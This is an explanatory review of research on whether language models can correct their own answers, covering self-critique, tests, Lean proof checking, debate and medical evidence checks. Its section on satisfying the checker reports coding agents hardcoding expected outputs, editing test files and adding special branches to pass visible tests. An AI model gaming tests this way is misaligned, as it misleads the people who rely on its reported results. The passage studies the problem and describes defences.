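Without the answer key, none of the prompts improved accuracy, and the losses vary too much to support a general rule. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CSQA collapsed after a prompt to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. With a neutral prompt to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model, lost only half a point on each set after two rounds, or one question out of 200. Llama 2 lost about 20 points with the same prompt.

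Huang and colleagues also found that the first prompt in one of the Self-Refine tasks did not clearly tell the model to use all the given concepts, so the feedback step added a requirement the model had not received. When the first prompt stated this requirement explicitly, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in one attempt, and revising that answer lowered the figure to 75.1%.

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid stereotypes or toxic language. For toxic text, results improved for about six rounds and then leveled off. On questions about social bias, results were best in the first round and stayed at that level. Because the first round already included the instruction, the gain on these questions came from the instruction, and revision added nothing.

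Reviews of the wider literature in 2024 came to similar conclusions. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the contradictory findings to the use of answer keys and weak first prompts. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which a prompted model's own feedback improved its answers on general tasks. It found that self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks unusually suited to it.

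### What newer studies found

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report both clear gains and severe losses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task, the model's starting accuracy, the first prompt and the rule for stopping.

The effect of the task is clearest in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, where Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without any answer key. One task, SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which require expert knowledge. The researchers report repairs and damage as shares of all questions. The table converts repairs to a share of the answers that were wrong at first, and damage to a share of those that were right.

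| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT errors repaired | SAT right answers spoiled | HLE accuracy | HLE errors repaired | HLE right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
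| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. This is strong evidence that intrinsic self-correction can work when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions.

The HLE scores also rose, but for a different reason. Four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and gained overall only because they had so few right answers to begin with. DeepSeek V3.1 would have lost about 23 points at the same rates if its starting accuracy had been 50%. A gain on very hard questions is therefore not evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

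Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to verify an answer in each subtask of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Subtasks with higher ratings tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it wasn't using the critique to decide which clues needed changing, and its score fell.

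Starting accuracy also explains opposite results on one task. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied one round of Self-Refine to the Game of 24:

| Model | Right at first | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38.8% | 18% | 63% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 33% | 65% | 33.7% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 85% | 13% | 86.7% |
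| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 33% | 45% | 52.0% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each corrected a third of their errors. GPT-4o changed an even larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its score almost doubled, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by 33 points. DeepSeek-R1 started with so many right answers that losing more than 6% of them would outweigh its corrections.

These damage rates are surprisingly high for a game in which a finished equation is easy to check. The output format may cause some of the damage. With another method, in which the model checks its answer against a list of questions, o3-mini's score fell from 86.7% to zero, which looks more like a formatting failure than bad arithmetic.

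Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the task before revising. The model lists the given values, the constraints and the type of problem, then uses this description to write a new answer. Across five tasks, this raised average accuracy from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1, while Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's to 36% and lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 61%. Restating the task may work because it makes the model focus on the question again instead of its draft. But the description could also improve a first attempt, so the gain need not come from correcting errors.

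A weak first prompt may likewise account for some of the gains in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, where Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on about 100 questions from each of seven sets. Averaged over multiple models, Self-Refine improved accuracy on all six sets where they tested it, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on CSQA to 22.1 on GPQA. But the GPQA baseline was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something was probably wrong with the first answers or with how the researchers extracted them. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but a chain-of-thought prompt alone reached 92.0%. The evidence for Self-Refine is better on competition math, where it scored 81.8%, compared with 75.1% for the baseline and 72.6% for chain of thought.

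The method also made a large difference. Reflexion, which has the model write down lessons from a failed attempt, normally relies on outside feedback. Without that feedback, accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points on five of the six sets.

Some studies still use an answer key, to test what a model can do with its help. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong answers along with the right ones. Each model wrote a hint that was not allowed to reveal the answer, then used the hint to try the question again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong, so no correct answer could be lost. The models might have got some of these questions right on a second try without a hint.

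Many hints were too general or made no sense, and longer hints tended to come with smaller gains. The researchers conclude that a model that can't correct itself when shown the right answer won't correct itself without it. This is reasonable for small models on these questions, though writing a hint without giving away the answer is harder than correcting a mistake. Some runs also had limits as low as 256 tokens, which leaves little room for a reasoning model.

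Larger models had similar trouble in *Illusions of reflection*, where Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight of them, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a known question. A separate check identified the failures, and the model explained what was wrong before trying again. Only failed questions were revised, so revision again could not spoil a valid one. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. But among the questions whose first fault the researchers had categorized, 81% had the same kind of fault after revision. Some repetition is inevitable if most failures are of one kind, such as copying.

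### Why the critic may repeat the mistake

When a model critiques its own draft, the draft is part of the input and can sway the critique, just as an early choice sways the rest of a response. Hiding the draft could help with this, but the model may still repeat a mistake that came from misunderstanding the question or lacking a fact, because the same weights produce both the draft and the critique.

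Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate the two by showing models the same error in different places. In one version, the error was in the user's message. In the other, Tsui put it in the model's own response and let the model continue. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it on its own text. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

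blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than a user's. If it reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 15% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 75%. The errors tested ranged from claiming that 1 + 1 is 3 to mistakes in long solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had no thinking mode or had it switched off, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

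Placing the error in the user's message also gives the model a new turn in which to respond, while the other version has it continue a response that may already look complete. The design cannot separate the effect of the new turn from the effect of whose error it is. The 64.5% was also measured on planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have known enough to notice more, but the result suggests that presenting a draft as someone else's work would repair few natural errors.

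Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 4.5% of the planted errors, and adding "Wait" raised that to 79.3%. With thinking on, it reached the right answer after 89.4%. Every response in this test contained an error, so the figures measure only repairs. Adding "Wait" might also lead a model to abandon right answers, which a developer would have to measure before using it.

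Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training data. In common collections of example conversations, the typical response contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a correction, while responses written by reasoning models contain dozens. Tsui also found that the internal states of two small models differed consistently depending on whether an error was the user's or the model's own. Shifting the state toward the one for a user's error led to more corrections, while a random shift of the same size mostly did not. "Wait" barely changed the state in this direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that current correction methods do not explain why generating a token would make its error harder to detect.

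### Training a model to correct itself

If models rarely see corrections in training, fine-tuning them on examples of corrections might help. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition math, then developed a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. The table again shows their figures converted to repair and damage rates.

| Training | Right at first | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
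|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 10% | 30% | 41.4% |
| Examples of the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 12% | 35% | 41.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 11% | 7% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 14% | 2% | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning failed for two reasons. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the examples, but not the different ones it made after training. It also learned to leave its answer almost unchanged, which avoids adding errors but fixes few. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first answer and the revision had the second problem too, because a model can earn the full reward by answering well the first time and then repeating that answer.

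SCoRe has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This forces it to improve by revising. In the second stage, both answers count, and the second earns a bonus of

α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and there is no adjustment if the answer stays right or stays wrong.

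Before SCoRe training, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4. The model mainly learned when to leave its answer alone, since 14.4 points of this 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The simpler approach of training for a single attempt reached 61.8% without any revision, 2.6 points below SCoRe. Corrections mattered more in programming, where revision raised accuracy on HumanEval from 52.4% to 64.6% and SCoRe almost doubled the share of problems corrected, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

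Success at correcting supplied errors is poor evidence that a model can correct its own. Training Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, but Tsui tested this on planted errors, so the result need not contradict the failure of fine-tuning. In Kumar and colleagues' programming tests, fine-tuning on pairs raised the repair rate for another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as much as SCoRe did. When that fine-tuned model revised its own programs, however, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

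Later methods use both approaches. Wan and colleagues describe S²R, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to check and correct itself, and STaSC, which repeatedly fine-tunes small models on their own corrections. ReVISE trains a model to verify its own answers.

### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models often check their work before giving a final answer, without a separate prompt. In Tsui's test, they had little or no blind spot. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what this checking achieves on the models' own answers. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on math problems and had another model mark every point where a chain reached a possible answer. They counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

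Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, since a good check should confirm right answers. The gain in accuracy is a better measure. If a model's first answers were right 75% of the time, a gain of 3 points would mean that reflection fixed a net one error in about eight. The study also leaves out changes of approach before the first complete answer, which were common in the grid task described earlier. Reasoning models may therefore correct many errors before they write an answer, but few afterwards.

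This also helps explain why they do so well on Tsui's planted errors. A model can often recognize a mistake that it would not have made itself. An answer it reached through its own long reasoning is more likely to rest on a misunderstanding that the model repeats when it checks the answer.

In a preliminary study, *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) found the opposite problem when they inserted complete correct solutions into the chains of thought of three open reasoning models on AIME 2024. The models often went on for thousands of tokens, doubting the solution and sometimes rejecting it. More checking can therefore lead a model to abandon a correct answer that is already in the text.

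Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from examples that contain reflections. They cut correct chains of thought after the first, second and later answers, up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest version than on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and corrections after the first answer for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the extra text shows the model more ways to solve each problem.

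Because late reflections change so little, a system can cut some of them short. Kang and colleagues built a version that takes the question into account and stops once a few plausible answers have appeared. It used 24.5% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by up to 2.9 points. This loss is about as large as the gain from reflection, so the method makes sense only where the saved computation is worth more than the lost accuracy.

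## Critique backed by tests, proof checkers and other models

Outside feedback can raise the repair rate by pointing to errors the model missed when critiquing itself. It can also lower the damage rate, because an answer that passes a check needs no revision. An answer key does both perfectly, but users don't have one in practice, and every substitute is sometimes wrong.

### How far to trust each source

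The table lists six sources of feedback, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Source | What it adds | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A check of every logical step against fixed rules | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem; rarely, a bug in the checker |
| Test suite | The results of running the program | Behavior that no test covers; tests that expect the wrong result |
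| Retrieved document | Facts the model may lack | Mistakes in the document; bad reasoning from a correct document |
| Separately trained verifier | Practice on graded solutions | Errors unlike those it trained on |
| Another model | Different training | Misconceptions that both models share |
| Fresh copy of the same model | A reading without the reasoning behind the draft | Misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge that every copy has |

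This order is only a rule of thumb, since a good verifier can be more useful than two easy tests. The most reliable sources also cover the fewest tasks, because a proof checker needs a problem stated in formal logic and a test suite needs something to run.

A language model can answer a question wrongly even when it has the right document. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the relevant Wikipedia passages for 100 questions from HotPotQA, and it answered 68% correctly. Strict matching against the answer key may have rejected a few good answers. Letting it retry the questions it had failed raised the score to 80%, but the researchers used the answer key to decide which ones to retry.

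### A loop with code and tests

For programming, Reflexion combines the model's written lessons from failed attempts with tests:

1. The model writes tests based on the task description. The system discards any that are not valid code and keeps up to six.
2. The model writes a program, and the system runs the tests on it.
3. If all the tests pass, the system submits the program.
4. If a test fails, the model reads the results and writes a short reflection on the cause.
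5. The model writes a new program with the reflection in its input, and the system runs the tests again.

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, or nothing if there isn't one. The first program sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. It passes a test with the list 1, 2, 3, but for 3, 5, 5 it returns 5 where the test expects 3. The model then generates a reflection that the program counted a repeated number twice. The next version removes duplicates first, passes both tests and becomes the final answer. It still crashes on the list 4, 4, which has only one distinct number, a case that neither test covered.

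A model that writes both the program and the tests can also misread the task the same way in both. Running the program adds information from outside the model, but the expected results still come from the model. If it had overlooked the word "distinct", its test would have expected 5 for the list 3, 5, 5, and the first program would have passed.

The table shows GPT-4's results on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The last two columns show how often the tests misled the system.

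| Problems | One attempt | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the tests | Right, among programs that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

For accuracy to fall on MBPP Python, the loop must have turned some correct programs into wrong ones. This can happen when a faulty test rejects a correct program and the model then changes it. On MBPP Python, 59% of the programs that failed their tests were in fact correct. Shinn and colleagues blame the loss on wrong programs that passed their tests, but this can't fully explain it. If a wrong first program passes, the system submits it, and the result is no worse than with a single attempt.

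The researchers also removed parts of the loop on the 50 Rust problems. Accuracy was 60% for a single attempt, 60% with tests but no written reflection, and 52% without tests. Each difference in accuracy is only four problems and could be due to chance, but the drop without tests fits the evidence that revising without outside information can do harm.

Even a crude outside signal can help a model abandon a bad plan. In AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, the system interrupted any run in which the model kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The model then wrote a note reflecting on the failure and started again. In one failed run, it picked up a mug before looking for the lamp it needed to examine the mug. It wrote that it should find the lamp first, and the next run succeeded. Over 12 rounds, the model completed 130 of 134 tasks, 22 percentage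 points more than when it restarted without notes.

### Verifying proofs written in prose

A proof in ordinary language has no tests to run, so another reader has to check it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same model as author and grader for problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students that requires full proofs. Their pipeline has six steps:

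1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigor above reaching an answer and tells the model to admit if the solution is incomplete.
2. The model reviews and improves its work.
3. With a separate grading prompt, the model checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the process returns to step 3.
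6. The system accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

The grading prompt distinguishes critical errors, which break the logic of the proof, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the grader skips everything that depends on it and checks the rest. At a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues. It must not correct the errors or fill the gaps.

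The pipeline solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, separately had the same models write 32 solutions per problem and pick the best, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini on a 2025 contest for university students, where it scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for the model alone. The university contest result is the stronger evidence for the pipeline because an outside group ran the test.

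Additional thinking probably accounts for part of these gains, which seem to contradict the poor record of self-critique. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request and almost always used them all in step 1. Each later step gave it a new allowance. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure several times per problem. They did not measure the grader's accuracy or compare the pipeline with other methods given equal compute, so the experiment cannot show how much the criticism contributed.

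Requiring a proof to pass five readings works well against the grader's random oversights. If the grader misses a certain error 20% of the time, independently on each reading, the error survives all five only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If the grader shares the misconception behind the error, it may miss the error every time. Requiring five passes also rejects more correct proofs. If the grader raises a false alarm on 10% of its readings, again independently, a correct proof passes all five only 59% of the time.

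All three models failed on Problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid in a certain way. Gemini found an easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement could use fewer. Its proof wrongly assumed that each tile had to lie entirely on one side of the uncovered squares. This looks like premature commitment to the first arrangement it found, and repeated checking did not lead it to a better one.

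In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, the verifier, to grade proofs. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned a higher reward the closer it came to their score. But it could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the reported problems were real, and made its judgment part of the reward. The average quality of the first verifier's reports, as scored by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the first may partly have learned to produce reports that the second scores highly.

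The model that writes the proofs had a similar weakness. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers changed its reward to make honesty worthwhile:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment

A model scores 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. It scores 0.24 for a worthless proof if it explains the flaws accurately, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect.

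For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports from its checks, preferably ones that had found problems, and wrote a new proof from each pair, making 512 per round. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human scored 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs, which would have given a user some warning.

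In these final runs, one trained model both wrote and checked the proofs. Training can therefore make a model a much better critic of its own work, at least where experts can grade examples. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, has since applied this approach to research mathematics by writing, verifying and revising proofs in prose. In a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Aletheia solved four open ones on its own.

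### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. A flawed proof will almost never pass, so a model can search by trial and error. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, used Lean this way to solve nine open Erdős problems. *Eureka* (2026) reports that a basic loop, which alternated between writing a proof and running Lean, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. Because the check was so reliable, the system could solve all nine without an elaborate search, which only made some of the solutions cheaper.

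Such searches can also be cheap. *Eureka* describes a public service that runs this kind of loop with an open-weight model. On PutnamBench, a set of contest problems written in a formal language, the service costs $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts.

Lean checks the proof of the formal statement it receives, but that statement may be a wrong translation of the original problem. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists these rules among the causes of wrong translations, along with missing brackets and forgotten conditions. A mistranslation can make a hard problem easy, and *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out that a model still gets full credit for proving an oversimplified version.

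The original wording of a problem can also be unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof in January 2026, when the published problem was too vague to show what Erdős had meant. Aristotle then proved a clarified version as well.

AlphaProof Nexus lets a model edit only marked parts of the file, to keep it from changing the question (*h1*, 2026). These parts contain the proof and, for some problems, values the model has to find, such as whether a conjecture is true or false.

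The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how thorough such checks can be. AI wrote the proof, which has 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for people to read. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers established within a day that experts had vetted the formal statement, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and not on an additional axiom that could have assumed the result.

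Independent checkers matter because a kernel can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in discoveries of such bugs during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone had asked it to. Many other results have had less scrutiny. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. A Xena blog post from the following month, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), notes that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on that code.

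### Debate between models

In a debate, several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they usually vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reported that debate did better than a single model on six tasks, even when the single model reflected on its own answer. But voting on the initial answers, without any debate, might also have helped.

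Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from that of voting. They had five copies of a model debate for two, three or five rounds under several arrangements, and compared the results with a vote on the five initial answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
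| Best debate arrangement | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone gave a larger gain than any of the debates, and longer debates usually did worse than short ones. For Qwen, though, the result depended on the type of question. The best debate arrangement scored 76% on simple arithmetic, against 99% for the vote, and it also scored lower on grade-school math. On the other five sets, it matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, also put debate slightly ahead on medical questions, at 84.2% against 82.4%.

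Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in which a model's belief is a set of counts, and the model adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer. Suppose a model starts with a total count of 10, of which 4 are for the right answer, and reads five answers that are each right with probability 0.4. On average, two of them are right, so its expected belief in the right answer becomes (4 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 0.4, the same as before. In their account, this belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual debates can move the model toward or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero.

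This argument assumes that models count answers and ignore how good the reasoning behind them is. If sound reasoning persuaded them more often than bad reasoning, accuracy would rise during the debate. The models' average accuracy stayed roughly flat, which suggests that the assumption is realistic for these small models but does not show that it holds for stronger ones. In another version, which requires an answer key, models kept any right answer once they had given it, and Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. When the models used the majority answer as a guide instead of the key, they reached about 76%, no better than a plain vote.

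### Auditing the points of disagreement

A vote discards the reasoning behind each answer, while a judge who reads every solution in full may miss the step that matters. AgentAuditor, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, compares solutions where they diverge:

1. The system splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings. This produces a tree whose forks mark disagreements.
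2. At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch.
3. The auditor selects the branch with the better support, considering facts, logic, the conditions of the problem and any added assumptions.
4. The system follows that branch to the next fork and eventually to an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case the auditor makes a mistake.

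In an example about sharing pizzas, the auditor rejected one branch that mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another that added a person, Kate, who was not in the question.

Auditing raised accuracy over voting by an average of about 3.2 percentage points across four ways of organizing the models and four sets of questions. After a debate, for instance, voting scored 56.3%, a judge that read whole solutions scored 55.9%, and the auditor scored 59.9%. The next table separates questions that the majority answered correctly from those that only a minority did.

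| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge reading whole solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Solving the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| Auditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Here too, critique helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. On GSM8K, the auditor rejects the majority answer in 2.7% of cases where it is right, and picks the right answer in 65.4% of cases where only a minority of samples reach it. It therefore beats a majority vote if there is at least one right minority for every 24 right majorities. The judge would need more right minorities than right majorities to break even. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on cases with competing right and wrong branches, which may account for part of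 its lead over the judge.

Auditing used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge, in addition to the tokens used to produce the solutions. The benefit shrinks as models improve. On GSM8K, the benefit was 3.3 to 4.1 points for a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Auditing also cannot help when every solution makes the same mistake, because there is no fork to examine.

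### Satisfying the checker instead of solving the problem

A loop that revises an answer until it passes a check will sometimes stop at a wrong answer. As in tree search, this risk grows with the number of attempts. Even if each wrong attempt has only a 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent wrong attempts will pass. This can happen without the model trying to cheat, but the risk is higher if the model can read the tests and write code to suit them, or if training rewards it for passing.

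*SpecBench* (2026) measures how far programs satisfy their tests without meeting the specification, using 30 large programming tasks such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests combine them. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, so the researchers use the gap between scores on the two sets as their measure. Some of that gap may come from ordinary bugs, since combining features is harder than handling each one separately.

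Coding agents sometimes cheat more blatantly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily write the expected outputs into the program or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both sometimes exploited this. A model reading the code was very good at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added little, perhaps because the problems are short and the trick is visible in the code. In a large program, a narrow solution can look legitimate. In an example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent fixing a software library added a special branch to suit the setup of a visible test. The code looks like a normal feature, but it may fail in other situations.

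Developers can reduce the risk by making the tests read-only and withholding some of them for a final check. If the model is told that it failed a withheld test and revises its program in response, passing that test later is weaker evidence that the program works.

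## Checking that the evidence suffices before answering

Votes, tree searches and self-critique all work with the information the model already has. If a patient's test results have not come back, sampling a hundred diagnoses and counting them will not supply the results. An evidence-sufficiency check is meant to keep the model from answering in such cases before it has all the evidence. Most of the recent experiments with such checks come from medicine, where premature closure is a known cause of diagnostic errors.

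### Defining the sufficiency point

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, define the sufficiency point for cases in which a model chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses and receives the evidence one item at a time. If C(t) is the set of diagnoses compatible with the first t items, the sufficiency point is the first moment at which only the correct one remains:

t* = min { t : C(t) contains only the correct diagnosis }

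An answer before t* is premature, and an answer after it is delayed. A model may also keep waiting until the evidence runs out and never answer.

In one case, a man has trouble hearing. The ten possible diagnoses include a ball of fungus in the middle ear, which is correct, and a buildup of fluid caused by a poorly working Eustachian tube.

| Items | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The man is 56, has slowly lost hearing in his right ear over a year, and had surgery on that eardrum 21 years ago |
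| 4–6 | Part of the eardrum has sunk inward, the rest is dull and thick, and sound does not pass through the ear well |
| 7–8 | Surgeons find clay-like material and thick brown fluid in the middle ear, and the small bones there look intact |
| 9 | Under the microscope, the tissue contains a tangle of branching fungal threads |

The evidence becomes sufficient at item 9. If a model diagnosed a fluid buildup after item 6, the diagnosis would be premature and wrong. A diagnosis of a fungus ball after item 7 would be right but still premature, because the findings up to that point do not rule out every alternative. A test that measures only accuracy would give that diagnosis full credit.

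The point at which the evidence suffices depends on the list of candidate diagnoses. Real doctors have no such list, and they sometimes have to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain.

### Answering when no option is right

Handler and colleagues tested whether five models would decline to answer when they should. They removed the correct option from 495 medical exam questions and told the models they could abstain. On average, the models still chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged abstaining when uncertain reduced this to about 48%.

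The table shows the results for one of the two exams, MedQA, and for 861 open-ended health questions. For the open-ended questions, it shows the share of responses that gave definite guidance when the model should have asked, declined or referred the person to a doctor.

| Model | MedQA, plain prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | Open-ended, plain prompt | Open-ended, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
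| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% |

Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions, but its accuracy fell substantially on questions that still had a correct option. The other four models' accuracy on those questions fell by only one percentage point on average.

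The exam questions are an imperfect test of evidence sufficiency because they describe the patient completely and omit only the right option. A model may identify the correct diagnosis and still pick the closest option. The open-ended questions are more relevant. The models answered too definitely in 73% to 96% of cases when a question lacked important context but contained no signs of danger, and in only 5% to 36% when the situation was urgent. This suggests that signs of danger affect the models' answers more than missing information does.

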